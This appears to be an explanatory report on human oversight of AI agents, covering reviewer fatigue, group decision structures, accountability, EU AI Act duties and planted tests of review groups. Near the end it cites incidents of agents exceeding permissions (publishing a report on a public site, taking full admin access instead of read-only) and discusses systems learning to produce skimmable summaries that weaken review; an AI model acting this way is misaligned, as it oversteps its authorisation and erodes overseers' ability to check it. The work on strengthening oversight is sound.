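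Rest does not fix this, because a rested reviewer also learns that nearly every request is harmless. Having software sort requests beforehand can help. If one request in 1,000 is harmful and the software correctly handles 950 of the harmless ones, the reviewer sees one harmful request in 50. Planted tests also make harmful requests less rare. In Anthropic's experiment, the catch rate fell over a session, which may be due as much to rarity and habituation as to tiredness.

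### Lost sleep and the early hours

*Fatigue, alcohol and performance impairment* (Dawson and Reid, 1997) compared the effects of staying awake with those of drinking. Forty people took a computer test of hand-eye coordination under two conditions: staying awake from 08:00 until noon the next day, and drinking alcohol every half-hour until their blood alcohol concentration reached about 0.10%. After 17 hours awake, they performed about as badly as they did at 0.05%, the legal limit for drivers in many countries, and after 24 hours, about as badly as at 0.10%.

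By that measure, a reviewer who has been awake for 19 hours should not be driving, let alone approving the deletion of a database. The comparison is rough, though, because the experiment tested how well people followed a target on a screen, not how well they weighed evidence. Everyone also started the day at the same time, so the experiment could not separate the effect of a long time awake from the effect of being up in the early hours, when the body is normally asleep. A reviewer on a night call is often affected by both.

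The effects of short nights accumulate, and people judge them poorly. In *The Cumulative Cost of Additional Wakefulness* (2003), Van Dongen, Maislin and colleagues studied 48 healthy adults. Some spent eight, six or four hours in bed each night for two weeks, while others went without sleep for three nights. Among those limited to six hours or less, lapses of attention increased day after day, and by the end they performed as badly as people who had missed one or two whole nights. Their ratings of their own sleepiness rose at first but then almost levelled off, even as their performance kept getting worse. Asking reviewers whether they are all right to continue is therefore a weak check.

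Sleep loss impairs some kinds of thinking more than others. *The impact of sleep deprivation on decision making* (2000), a review of earlier studies, concluded that a short period without sleep does not impair performance on complex, rule-based and logical tasks, apparently because people find them interesting and try harder. Sleep loss does impair decisions that involve surprises, new ideas, distractions, changes of plan or communication. A tired engineer may therefore run a familiar database query correctly but fail to see that the result means the plan should be stopped.

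A later laboratory study at Washington State University had similar results. Ferguson's *Research shows sleep loss impedes decision making in crisis* reports that the researchers simulated high-stakes decisions and found that people without sleep had trouble adapting to the unexpected. In WVTF's radio report on the study, *short on sleep you could be a disaster waiting to happen* (2015), one of the researchers says that people who haven't slept don't second-guess themselves as much as they should. The report calls the study preliminary. The study's participants stayed awake for two days, much longer than most people called in to an outage have been awake.

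Rules about alcohol and illness need less research to justify them. People on call usually know that they must stay sober, but a colleague phoned at midnight as a last resort had no such duty and may have been drinking. Medicines for allergies or pain can also cause drowsiness. Even someone who has slept well may be groggy for the first half-hour after waking, so a replacement woken at 02:45 may still be groggy when the company wants a verdict at 02:50.

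### The dispute over decision fatigue

It is much less certain whether making many decisions harms later ones in someone who has slept normally. Researchers call this supposed effect *decision fatigue*. Its best-known evidence comes from *Extraneous factors in judicial decisions* (Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso, 2011), which examined 1,112 rulings by eight experienced Israeli judges, mostly on requests for parole. Two meal breaks divided each day into three sessions. Prisoners succeeded about 65% of the time at the start of each session and almost never at the end.

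Danziger and colleagues suggested that tired judges defaulted to the easier decision, leaving the prisoner in prison. Favourable rulings took longer (7.4 minutes against 5.2) and needed longer written verdicts. The number of cases already heard predicted refusals better than the time elapsed, though the two were closely related.

After interviewing lawyers, a judge and officials, Weinshall-Margel and Shapard (2011) objected in *Overlooked factors in the analysis of parole decisions* that the order of the cases was not random. Prisoners without a lawyer usually came last in a session and were less likely to get parole anyway. The original researchers replied that the decline remained after they took legal representation into account.

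The size of the effect is also suspicious. Glöckner (2016), in *The irrational hungry judge effect revisited*, converted the fall into a standard measure, the difference in averages divided by the spread of the data, and got 1.96. Psychologists usually call 0.8 large. He then simulated a judge who never tires but avoids starting a long case just before a break. Suppose five minutes remain. In Glöckner's simulation, 12% of favourable cases are short enough to fit, compared with 46% of unfavourable ones. Since about 36% of all cases end favourably, the share of favourable rulings among cases that fit is

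(0.36 × 0.12) / (0.36 × 0.12 + 0.64 × 0.46) ≈ 13%.

Careful timekeeping alone could thus produce much of the decline. This explanation requires the judge to guess roughly how long the next case will take. When Glöckner simulated judges who made no such guesses, the decline appeared only if successive rulings were related and the last 5% of cases in each session were dropped, as they had been in the original study.

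Two of the original researchers later studied the same parole system with new data. In *Early Release via Parole and Recidivism*, Meier, Levav and colleagues (2025) analysed 804 rulings without dropping the last cases of each session. The chance of parole fell from about 60% to about 30%, which is still a large decline but much smaller than before. They found little evidence that lawyers or timekeeping explained it. They also report that, according to officials, the prison service set the order of cases at random, which contradicts what Weinshall-Margel and Shapard were told. The paper is preliminary, and two of the researchers have an earlier result to defend.

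Two large studies have found little support for a related theory, *ego depletion*, which holds that self-control draws on a limited supply, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. In *A multilab preregistered replication of the ego-depletion effect*, 23 laboratories tested more than 2,100 people. Glöckner gives the result as 0.04 on the scale where the judges scored 1.96, which was not significantly different from zero. In *A Multisite Preregistered Paradigmatic Test of the Ego-Depletion Effect* (2021), Vohs and colleagues tested 3,531 people in 36 laboratories and found a non-significant effect of 0.06. When they included the participants they had excluded, the effect was a significant 0.08, and it seemed larger in people who reported more fatigue. They had not planned that analysis as a test of the theory, and an effect of that size would hardly matter to a review group.

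The most relevant workplace study is *No evidence for decision fatigue using large-scale field data from healthcare* (Andersson, Lindberg and colleagues, 2025). Nurses on a Swedish medical helpline rated on a five-level scale how urgently each caller needed care. The researchers fixed their hypotheses and analysis before they obtained the data, which covered 231,076 calls and 174 nurses. Their best comparison used 9,648 calls from afternoons when two shifts overlapped. Nurses near the end of the morning shift had worked for 6.5 hours on average and taken about 26 calls, while those on the afternoon shift had worked for 0.6 hours and taken about four. Both groups received calls from the same queue in nearly random order.

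If fatigue made nurses more cautious, the morning shift should have given higher ratings. Its ratings were higher by 0.07 of a level, a difference that chance could explain. Andersson and colleagues also found no convincing evidence that tired nurses fell back on their usual rating for a type of complaint, or that ratings changed after a break. In all four main tests, the data were at least 22 times more likely if fatigue had no effect than if it had the predicted effect.

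In the same records, nurses gave the highest rating to 14.8% of calls at around 08:00 and 21.1% at around midnight. Different patients call at night, when other clinics are closed, so this difference isn't good evidence of decision fatigue. Many earlier studies of decision fatigue relied on the time of day or the order of cases. *An integrative review on unveiling the causes and effects of decision fatigue* covers 23 articles, including a study of 605,835 earnings forecasts, which found that analysts became less accurate as they issued more forecasts in a day. Having less time for each forecast could also explain the decline, since analysts may issue more on hectic days.

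The helpline study did not measure tiredness directly, and it examined how ratings shifted, not whether they were correct. The nurses also had software that guided them through symptoms. The study tested hours on shift, so it does not contradict the evidence on lost sleep. But its results make it hard to use decision fatigue to justify a fixed rule such as "no more than 20 decisions a day". Habituation and rare dangers are better reasons to limit requests.

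Even if judges do tire, it isn't obvious what tired reviewers of AI agents would do. Refusing was the easier choice for the judges, but approving is easier for reviewers when it takes one keypress and refusing requires a written reason.

### A tired member in a group

A group can protect against one tired member if the others notice what that person misses and still make an effort themselves. *Effects of Sleep Loss on Team Decision Making* (Baranski, Thompson and colleagues, 2007) describes an experiment in which 16 four-person teams went through 30 hours of sleep loss and continuous mental work. Three members of each team judged military threats on a screen and sent their assessments to a leader, who made the final decision. Sleep loss made the teams slower and less accurate, but it impaired performance less when people worked in a team than when they did the same task alone. The researchers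 suggested that being in a team kept people motivated.

An earlier study by Hoeksema-van Orden and colleagues (1998) found instead that tired people made less effort in a group. Baranski and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the task, because their team members depended on one another's work. This is another reason to give each reviewer a source that nobody else is checking.

Neither result shows that a tired team is safe. Managed Healthcare Executive (2026), a trade publication, describes research in which cooperation fell noticeably after 21 hours awake and teams could no longer work together effectively by hour 36. The teams overestimated how well they were doing. The published scores are hard to interpret because they include an average self-rating of 10.44 on what the article calls a 10-point scale.

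Barnes and Hollenbeck (2009), in *Sleep Deprivation and Decision-Making Teams*, combined research on sleep with research on groups. They proposed that a team's accuracy keeps falling as sleep loss increases, though not in a straight line, and that the task, the team's structure and its social relations can lessen or worsen the damage. Their paper is theoretical, but simple arithmetic shows why structure should matter. Suppose, using invented figures, that a rested reviewer catches 80% of harmful actions, a tired one catches 40%, and their mistakes are independent.

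| Three reviewers | Catch rate if anyone can veto | Catch rate by majority vote |
|---|---|---|
| All rested | 99.2% | 89.6% |
| One tired | 97.6% | 76.8% |
| All tired | 78.4% | 35.2% |
| One tired, and only that person can see the danger | 40.0% | 0% |

When any one reviewer can veto an action, two rested reviewers almost make up for a tired one, provided that all three can see the same danger. But if only the database engineer can tell that orders are missing, and the engineer is tired, the group is exactly as reliable at catching that problem as the engineer is.

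The figures for an all-tired group are probably too optimistic. People who have worked through the same night have the same sleep debt at the same hour, and have often spent that night committed to the same plan. If sleep loss makes it harder to abandon a plan, they may all overlook the same warning. Replacing a tired reviewer with a rested one helps more than adding another tired one. Even if their mistakes were independent, a fourth tired reviewer would raise the catch rate under a veto from 78.4% to 87.0%, while replacing one of the three with a rested person would raise it to 92.8%.

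### The argument that oversight wears down the overseer

Reviewers can also be impaired because their knowledge has faded from disuse, which sleep cannot fix. Mitchell and colleagues argue that working with AI agents causes this decline, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer". They start from what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called an irony of automation in 1983. The more an automated system does, the less its operators practise and the less they know about what it is doing. When something unusual happens and they have to step in, they are poorly prepared.

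Mitchell and colleagues add that tired reviewers may also affect what AI systems learn, because developers often train the systems on people's reactions. If a tired reviewer approves any plan that reads smoothly, and training treats the approval as a sign of good work, the system may learn to produce confident summaries that are easy to skim, which would make the next review even more superficial. This could happen without developers intending it, whenever they reward approval that no longer reflects careful checking.

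One of the three objections the paper answers is that the effects are small and people will adapt, as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, whereas an agent acts, and its overseer has to follow a plan with many steps while it runs. It also argues that agents are improving too quickly for people to catch up. These points reasonably explain why overseeing agents is hard, but they don't show that people fail to get better at it.

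Better tools can solve only part of the problem, though critics may also say they will solve all of it. Mitchell and her co-authors partly agree with these critics and propose several such tools. But people have to be alert and skilled to use an explanation well, and no tool can shorten a shift or match a reviewer's knowledge to the task. This argument is convincing, because the database engineer would still have been short of sleep with a better display.

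The last objection is that human oversight will become unnecessary once AI systems reliably do what people want. The paper responds that nobody has demonstrated such systems and that current rules still require oversight. It adds that training on people's preferences will not solve the problem by itself, because people often prefer fluent and agreeable answers that make them less sceptical. These points support keeping human review for now, but they don't establish whether it will still be needed later.

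The paper argues a position without reporting a new experiment, and its evidence is uneven. It draws on developers' accounts of struggling to stay engaged, on research into older automation, and on early evidence of weaker brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model. Most of this concerns people who use AI to do a task, and writing an essay with AI is very different from approving a server command. To test the claim directly, researchers could follow overseers for several months and compare them with colleagues who still do the same work by hand. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026) also warns that using AI may erode the expertise needed to oversee it. Both papers cite Bainbridge, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

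It is easier to accept the weaker claim that people who stop doing a job gradually get worse at judging whether someone else has done it well, and that claim is enough to justify regular practice. An engineer who reviews database actions could restore a backup by hand every month, which would also test the backup. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such exercises, along with moving people between AI-assisted and unassisted versions of the same task. If their stronger claim is wrong, the organisation will have lost a few hours of an engineer's time.

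### Limits, handovers and standing down

Unlike asking people to concentrate, breaks and rotations still work when a reviewer's judgement is failing. Other fields already have similar limits. Section 26.205 of the US nuclear regulations sets them for operators, maintenance staff and others whose work affects a plant's safety. Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* (2016), a widely read book on running large software services, gives advice on being on call. Nobody has tested the rules in the last column of this table on groups reviewing AI agents.

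| | US nuclear plants | Google's on-call advice | Suggested for review groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours | At most 16 hours of work in any 24, 26 in any 48 and 72 in any 7 days | Plans around 12-hour shifts | No approval of an irreversible action after 16 hours awake |
| Rest | Normally 10 hours between work periods, and 34 hours off in any 9 days | Rotas large enough to give people time off call | The same breaks as nuclear staff |
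| Load | No limit on the number of decisions | At most two incidents per 12-hour shift | A limit based on the group's own catch rates |
| Nights | Allowed | Teams in different time zones where possible | At least one reviewer for whom it is daytime |

The nuclear limits apply to hours worked, not hours awake. Someone who gets up at 07:40, works from 09:00 to 17:30 and returns at 23:00 has worked about 12 hours by 02:40 but has been awake for 19. The 16-hour limit would not stop this person, although the required 10-hour break normally would. Google's advice treats the number of incidents as the main burden, because each one brings hours of investigation and repair. A review group needs to consider both lack of sleep and the number of requests, since either can be a problem without the other.

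The 16-hour limit is a judgement based on Dawson and Reid's result at 17 hours, with an hour's safety margin. Their experiment doesn't show that people suddenly become unsafe at that point. There is even less basis for a universal limit on requests, because the capacities in Turan's model were assumptions. An organisation has to find the point at which its own reviewers start missing things.

People judge their own alertness poorly, so a fitness check should instead ask when they woke up, how long they have slept in the past 24 and 48 hours, whether they have had alcohol or any medicine that causes drowsiness, and whether they are ill. People can still give false answers, but they are less likely to be mistaken about when they woke up than about how alert they feel. Software can apply the limits, and someone outside the group can handle unclear cases. A poor result on a short reaction-time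 test can be a further reason to replace a reviewer. A good result should never override the limits, because a tired person may do well for a few minutes and the test does not measure judgement. The company should keep only the result, "fit" or "not fit", and no record of its employees' health.

A reviewer who hands over to a replacement should leave a note listing what the group has decided, what remains open, and which facts somebody has checked and when. The reviewer's suspicions should be listed separately from those facts. The replacement should record a verdict before seeing the outgoing reviewer's. If possible, the two should also talk, because a tired reviewer may forget to write down something that a question would bring to mind.

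A tired reviewer who steps down can still point out dangers. Suppose, for illustration, that a tired expert has a 50% chance of noticing a particular danger and a rested but less experienced colleague has a 60% chance. If their mistakes are independent and either can raise an alarm, there is an 80% chance that at least one of them notices it. This suggests a rule that a tired reviewer's approval does not count, but a refusal with a specific reason stands until a rested person has checked that reason.

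Nuclear workers can declare themselves too fatigued to work safely. Members of review groups should have the same right, without losing pay or getting a mark on their record. The right is of little use without replacements, because people will stay on to avoid waking a friend or abandoning the others. A company has to put replacements on the rota and pay them. It should also be suspicious if nobody uses this right in a year of night calls. When no replacement is available, an irreversible action should wait.

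### Replacing the database engineer at 02:40

In the invented example, the database engineer got up at 07:40 and passed the 16-hour limit at 23:40, three hours before the request arrived. A fitness check would have revealed this before anyone voted, however alert the engineer felt. The engineer's refusals still count, so the deletion stays blocked. The engineer may also approve the switch to the standby, which is reversible, while the incident lead checks each command. The company then wakes the next database engineer on its list, who takes half an hour to become fully alert and compares the databases again before seeing the first engineer's verdict. The new reviewer finds the same 47 missing minutes but doesn't know this system as well. The first engineer knows that the standby once fell behind after an upgrade, and that one backup job reports success even when it has copied nothing. In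 a ten-minute phone call, the first engineer describes the upgrade problem but forgets to mention the backup job, and remembers it only after sleeping, when there is still time before the next vote.

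## Who answers for a shared decision

The company could still lose its orders because the database engineer forgot to mention the backup job. If the group approves the deletion at its next vote and the data can't be recovered, at least four people will have contributed to the decision, and each could blame another. Responsibility also matters before any harm happens, because people who don't expect to answer for a decision have less reason to check it.

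### How responsibility shrinks in a group

*Diffusion of responsibility* is the tendency to feel less obliged to act when other people could act instead. In the best-known experiment, Darley and Latané's *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies* (1968), students talking over an intercom heard one of the others apparently have a seizure. Before it ended, 85% of those who believed nobody else could hear it had reported it, compared with 31% of those who believed four others could. Reporting a seizure has little in common with reading a command log, so this is only indirect evidence about approval requests.

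The same thing could happen in a review group, because each person's check matters less when others are checking too. Suppose three reviewers can each veto an action, each catches 80% of harmful actions, and their mistakes are independent. The other two both miss a harmful action only 4% of the time (0.2 × 0.2), so one person's check makes a difference 1/25 as often as it would if that person reviewed alone. If the three also split any blame equally, each person's incentive to check falls to 1/75 of what it would be alone.

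Conscience and professional pride will keep most people's effort from falling that far. But telling all three reviewers that each is fully responsible removes only the division by three. The factor of 25 remains until each reviewer checks something that nobody else checks, or until the organisation judges each reviewer's verdict as well as the group's result. The second remedy fits Cymek's monitoring experiment, in which teammates who expected individual feedback kept up their effort.

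Groups may also hand part of the responsibility to the AI. In the experiment on predicting reoffending, Chiang and colleagues found that groups gave the algorithm more credit than individuals did for correct decisions it had helped them make. This doesn't show that groups would blame an AI for harm, and they note that few studies examine how people divide accountability. But a group that gives an AI agent some of the credit for good decisions may also hold it partly responsible for bad ones. An agent cannot compensate customers or lose its job, so nobody bears the share of responsibility that the group assigns to it.

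### Blame on the nearest person

When a shared decision causes harm, blame often falls on one person. In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can take the blame for its failure even if they had little control over what it did, which protects the technology and its makers. One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a control-room light suggested that a valve had closed when it was stuck open, and the misled operators reduced the flow of cooling water.

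Approval software can produce the same result. If an action runs as soon as the last required approval arrives, the log links it to whoever approved last. That person may have seen two colleagues' approvals and a summary that left out the danger. The people who designed the summary and planned the night rota do not appear in the log. Software can reduce this problem by holding all verdicts until the vote closes, then recording the action as the group's decision.

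Some operators deserve blame, such as a reviewer who approves a request without opening it. To judge a case, an organisation can ask what other competent reviewers would have done with the same screen, time and authority. In Anthropic's experiment, 910 of the 1,053 testers approved the dangerous command, so disciplining one of them would have fixed very little. If nine in ten colleagues would have refused, the organisation needs to look more closely at the reviewer's own conduct.

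### When having to answer improves judgement

Making people justify their decisions does not reliably make them think better. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the Effects of Accountability*, reviewed the research and found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking mainly when several conditions are met. People need to learn, before they form an opinion, that they will have to justify it, because those who have already committed themselves tend to defend what they did. They should not know what their audience thinks, because people who know what the audience wants tend to lean towards it. The audience should be well informed, care about accuracy, have a legitimate reason to ask, and be interested in how people decide rather than in a particular outcome.

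A manager who keeps asking why customers are still offline is therefore a poor choice to hold a review group accountable. An engineer from another team would be better. Each month, the engineer would read a random sample of decision records and ask reviewers how they reached their verdicts. The sample should include decisions that ended well, since most careless approvals do no harm. Reviewers should know about these checks before they see their first request. If they learn that they must justify their separate verdicts only after giving them, they could be more inclined to defend their first answer.

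In *Accountability and Automation Bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) tested the effect of accountability in a simulated flight task with an automated aid. Participants who were held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions showed less automation bias. It may therefore matter what people are accountable for, and a reviewer who answers only for speed has little reason to be careful. The aid was much simpler than a current AI agent, and participants did not decide as a group.

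### Three ways to divide responsibility

| Arrangement | Strongest case for it | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Equal joint responsibility: everyone answers for the whole decision | Anyone may question anything, and nobody can dismiss a danger as someone else's job | Each person relies on the others |
| A decision owner with advisers: one person decides after hearing the rest | One person knows that they must be satisfied, and everyone knows whom to ask | The owner overrules the only adviser who understands the danger |
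| Separate responsibility for separate questions: each person answers for one part | Every check matters, and each question goes to someone able to answer it | A danger falls between two questions |

Equal responsibility suits two engineers who can each read and understand all of a short script. It works less well when only one member of the group can interpret the evidence, because the others must answer for something they cannot judge. Having a decision owner with advisers is quick, so it is useful for reversible actions during an outage.

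When reviewing an irreversible action requires several kinds of knowledge, the best starting point is to ask each reviewer a separate question. However, everyone may answer correctly and still miss something. For example, the database engineer might confirm that a copy is complete and the security engineer that it preserves the evidence, while nobody asks whether the agent can delete the copy too.

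A decision owner can cover these gaps without taking over the decision. Each reviewer answers for one question and can veto the action, and the owner cannot override a veto. The owner answers for the process, including giving every question to someone fit to answer it, asking what nobody has checked, and recording the result. If a reviewer misreads a database, the owner answers for choosing that reviewer and for whether anyone repeated the check, but not for the misreading. Nobody has tested this combination on groups reviewing AI agents.

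### The decision record

A useful record lets someone who was absent reconstruct what the group knew when it decided. The entries below are for the first time the group refused the deletion in the invented example.

| Field | What it should contain | Entry for the deletion |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The exact action, the result and the decision owner | Delete the original database: refused. Owner: security engineer |
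| Verdicts | Every version, with names and estimated chances of harm | Database engineer: no (95%). Security engineer: yes (5%, then 2%), then no. Incident lead: yes (10%), then no |
| Reasons | The facts each person relied on and where they came from | Direct query, run twice: the standby has no orders after 01:34 |
| Dissent | Any objection or remaining concern, in that person's own words | No dissent. Incident lead: "The disk may fill up before we have a copy." |
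| Time spent | When each person opened the evidence and answered | Incident lead first answered before the disk reading arrived |
| Not checked | Questions that nobody answered, and why | Whether any backup can be restored |
| Interests | What any reviewer gains or loses from the result | Incident lead is responsible for restoring service |

The "not checked" field is probably the most useful one for the next vote, because the group can start with what is listed there. The software should not allow the field to be left blank. A group that believes it has checked everything should have to write that down, so that colleagues can question the claim.

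Approval times are most informative when they are very short. If a reviewer approves a long request four seconds after it appears, that is strong evidence that they did not read it.

Software should record the times and verdicts, and reviewers should write the reasons. Once the vote closes, reviewers can add corrections but cannot change the original entries, since people who know how a decision turned out may misremember what they believed beforehand. If managers punish every honest mistake, reviewers will learn to write vague reasons. A company could promise not to discipline people for mistakes they record honestly, but still discipline anyone who falsifies a record.

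### What EU law requires

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of *high-risk* AI systems, including some used in education, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. An agent that repairs an ordinary company's database would probably not count as high-risk. The Act divides the duties between the *provider*, which develops the system and puts it on the market, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it.

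The European Commission's *Article 14* page gives the amended text as of 27 July 2026, and its *Article 26* page sets out the deployer's duties.

| Provision | Who has the duty | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Article 14(4)(b) | Provider | Enable overseers to remain aware that they may rely too much on the system's output (automation bias) |
| Article 14(4)(d) and (e) | Provider | Enable overseers to disregard or reverse the output and to stop the system safely |
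| Article 14(5) | Provider, through measures in the system or for the deployer to apply | Ensure that the deployer does not act on certain remote biometric identifications until at least two people have separately verified and confirmed them |
| Article 26(2) | Deployer | Assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support |

The duties in Article 14(4) apply "as appropriate and proportionate". Article 14(5) comes closest to requiring a review group. It covers systems that identify people at a distance, for example from their faces. Two people with the necessary competence, training and authority must confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, so either can block the action. This rule does not apply in law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats it as disproportionate. The Act's recital 73, which Mishcon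 de Reya reproduces, says that the two people may come from the same organisation and that one may be the system's operator.

Neither article requires a decision owner or a review group for other high-risk systems. Article 26(3), in the text published by activeMind.legal, leaves deployers free to organise their own resources when they carry out the provider's oversight measures. But they still need evidence that the right people are in place. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that teams often assume an organisational chart is enough. A chart doesn't show whether anyone had the training or authority to refuse a particular action.

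These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The new dates are 2 December 2027 for high-risk systems listed in Annex III of the Act, including those for biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for those covered by the product-safety laws in Annex I, according to the Slovenian regulator AKOS.

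The duty to make overseers aware of automation bias may be hard to enforce. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that awareness is an internal state and that one bad decision rarely proves bias. Re-enacting the review as an experiment would usually cost too much, so a court would probably rely on experts. They could examine the instructions overseers received or check the timing of their decisions for signs of inattention.

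People may also disagree about what the right decision was. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring system whose provider treats a group's selection rate as unfair if it is below 80% of the highest group's rate. The system invites three of ten women and four of ten men, so the women's rate is 75% of the men's. An overseer who accepts this result may have trusted the system too much, or may have considered the process and judged it fair.

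Another problem is that the Act places the awareness duty on the provider, although the deployer controls many causes of automation bias, such as workload. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers plausibly share the duty where they control the causes. They fear that providers will only tell overseers that the bias exists, and they want the law to require measures that reduce it. A "Verify" reminder had no effect in Skitka's earlier flight experiment, which gives this concern some support. But stronger measures could make overseers reject too many correct outputs, which would harm the deployer and the people whose cases it decides.

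*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes ways regulators could check oversight, from simple checklists to costly experiments that measure whether it works. A checklist could confirm that a company has two verifiers, but not that the second one looks at the evidence.

### Company rules for AI-made changes

In March 2026, news reports said that Amazon would require senior engineers to approve AI-assisted changes by junior and mid-level colleagues. Rogelberg (2026), in *‘Proceed with caution’*, attributes the claim to the Financial Times and notes that Amazon denied it. Amazon's own statement also describes reports of new approval requirements for engineers working with AI tools as false, so the reported rule is not a confirmed example of senior sign-off.

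Amazon does confirm that it introduced a different rule, "mandatory peer review for production access" (access to live systems), after a December 2025 outage that affected AWS Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending. Amazon's statement does not limit the rule to AI tools. It also doesn't specify whether a colleague reviews each change or only the decision to grant access, and it gives no evidence about how well the rule works.

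The e-signature software company Docusign holds human reviewers accountable for code that reaches production, according to IT Brew's *How Docusign is leaning in on AI (and code review and champions)*. Its chief technology officer says AI has helped create about three-quarters of the company's new code. Docusign's guidelines also call for labels on AI-assisted changes and proof that the code was tested before review. These rules give reviewers something to check, which makes it fairer to hold them accountable.

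The Amazon outages also led to a dispute over blame. According to GeekWire, the Financial Times cited four people who said the December outage lasted 13 hours and involved Amazon's AI coding tool, Kiro. Amazon blamed user error in the form of misconfigured access controls. *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, published in the newsletter Last Week in AWS, accused the company of defending its AI's reputation more than its engineers'. This resembles the pattern Elish describes, but outsiders cannot tell how much control the engineers had, and misconfigured access may well have been the main cause.

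In one of the retail website's outages in March 2026, an engineer followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon called this a user error too, but acknowledged that its systems had let the error spread further than they should have. A record that named only the engineer would leave out the outdated page, the tool's bad advice and the systems' failure to contain the error.

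### Pressure to approve

Clear responsibilities will not help much if reviewers lose something whenever they refuse. Suppose a miss is again 99 times as bad for the company as a wrongful refusal, so reviewers should refuse any action with more than a 1% chance of harm. A reviewer who bears the full consequences of a refusal, perhaps by missing a target, but only a third of the blame for a miss would prefer to approve any action with less than about a 2.9% chance of harm (1 ÷ 34). A bonus for every approval would raise that threshold.

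Output targets can pressure reviewers to approve changes even when no one orders them to. The software company that He and colleagues studied wanted to double the number of merged changes per engineer, and its reviewers came to approve many more changes without comment. The study cannot show how much of this increase the target caused. An organisation can reduce the pressure by counting well-reasoned refusals as completed work and leaving approvals out of individual targets.

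Reviewers also need uninterrupted time. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) cites an analysis of 164,000 workers by ActivTrak, which sells work-monitoring software. After workers adopted AI tools, their time in email, messaging and chat more than doubled, and their time for focused work fell by 9%. The figures do not cover approval requests specifically, but a company that expects AI to free up time for reviews should check whether it has.

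A reviewer may also hesitate to reject an action their own manager wants. Where possible, the group reviewing an irreversible action should not include both a manager and someone whose pay or promotion that manager decides. A senior reviewer from another team can bring the same experience with less influence over the others.

People may also benefit from approval because they set the agent's task, built the agent or promised a customer a result. They often know more about the action than anyone else, so excluding them completely could make the review worse. They can explain the request and answer questions, but they should not be the decision owner or the only person to check the fact that an irreversible action depends on. This restriction is stricter than the EU's two-person rule, which allows the system's operator to be one of the verifiers.

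Reviewers who have an interest in saying no can also distort a review. A security team whose managers count only breaches has little reason to care how long customers wait. Its members should have to answer for wrongful refusals as well as for harmful actions they miss, or they may block harmless actions to protect themselves.

### Responsibility for the 02:40 decisions

In the invented example, the security engineer owns the decision about the deletion because they are rested and have no target for restoring service. The replacement database engineer answers for whether the copy is complete and usable, and the incident lead answers for the disk deadline and the cost of waiting. The lead also owns the switch to the standby, which the company can reverse, but not the irreversible deletion, because the lead told the agent to get customers back online. After sleeping, the first database engineer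 adds the unreliable backup job to the "not checked" field. The operations manager answers for a rota that relied on someone who had been awake for 19 hours.

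## Testing whether the review works

A company can choose good reviewers, let them rest and record their decisions, and still not know how many harmful actions they approve. It can't learn this from the approval rate, because a group that approves 97% of requests may be reading carefully and finding little wrong, or may hardly be reading at all.

In this invented example, two groups each handle 1,000 requests, 20 of them harmful, and each group refuses 30.

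| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% |
| Harmful actions refused, out of 20 | 18 | 2 |
| Harmless actions refused, out of 980 | 12 | 28 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 10% |
| Wrongful refusals | 1.2% | 2.9% |

A manager who counts approvals sees no difference between the groups, although group A approves two harmful actions and group B approves 18. Managers could learn more from the approval rate if they knew how many requests were harmful. In ordinary work nobody knows this, so an organisation has to add some requests whose right answer it already knows. A *planted test* is a known harmful request, made safe in advance, that someone inserts to see whether reviewers catch it.

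### Running a planted test

The steps below are based on airport screening and on proposals for testing people who use AI. Nobody has tested the whole procedure on review groups.

1. *Write a realistic request.* Good material includes the company's own near misses and published cases, such as the 290 reports of damaged files in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Anthropic describes two more incidents that would make good tests. In one, an agent could not upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. In the other, an agent was supposed to set up read-only access to billing and chose a role with full administrative control. Reviewers must be able to find the fact that exposes the danger with their usual tools. An expert from outside the group should try the test first, because if nobody could pass it, a failure says nothing about the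 reviewers' care.
2. *Write a harmless twin.* The twin looks the same but lacks the danger. A group that refuses both versions has probably not found the decisive fact.
3. *Make approval safe.* Software disconnects the request from the tool that would carry it out. The software should also cancel the test if a real emergency begins.
4. *Insert it at a random time.* The times should include nights, busy periods and the ends of shifts. Only the author of the test and one person who can cancel it should know when it is coming.
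5. *Score each person and the group.* The software records every separate verdict, the group's decision and whether anyone named the decisive fact. If one reviewer caught the danger and then gave way in the discussion, the individual scores will show it.
6. *Debrief straight after the decision.* Reviewers learn that the request was a test, see the fact that gave it away and explain what they checked. The software should never tell them during a review that a request is not a test, because they might take that to mean it is safe.

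### Artificial threats in airport screening

Airports have used planted tests for at least two decades. In *threat image projection*, software adds a stored picture of a bomb, gun or knife to the X-ray image of a passenger's bag and records whether the screener raises the alarm. The screener immediately learns whether the threat was artificial. Airports typically do this with 1% to 4% of bags. The evidence comes from people searching images for objects, so it applies only indirectly to approval requests.

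In *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025), Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million of these tests, which 728 screeners at one European airport took between 2015 and 2019. They compared the scores with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to smuggle real prohibited items past the same screeners. Screeners who did well on the artificial threats also did better on the real items. A score one standard deviation higher was associated with nearly 50% higher odds of catching a smuggled item.

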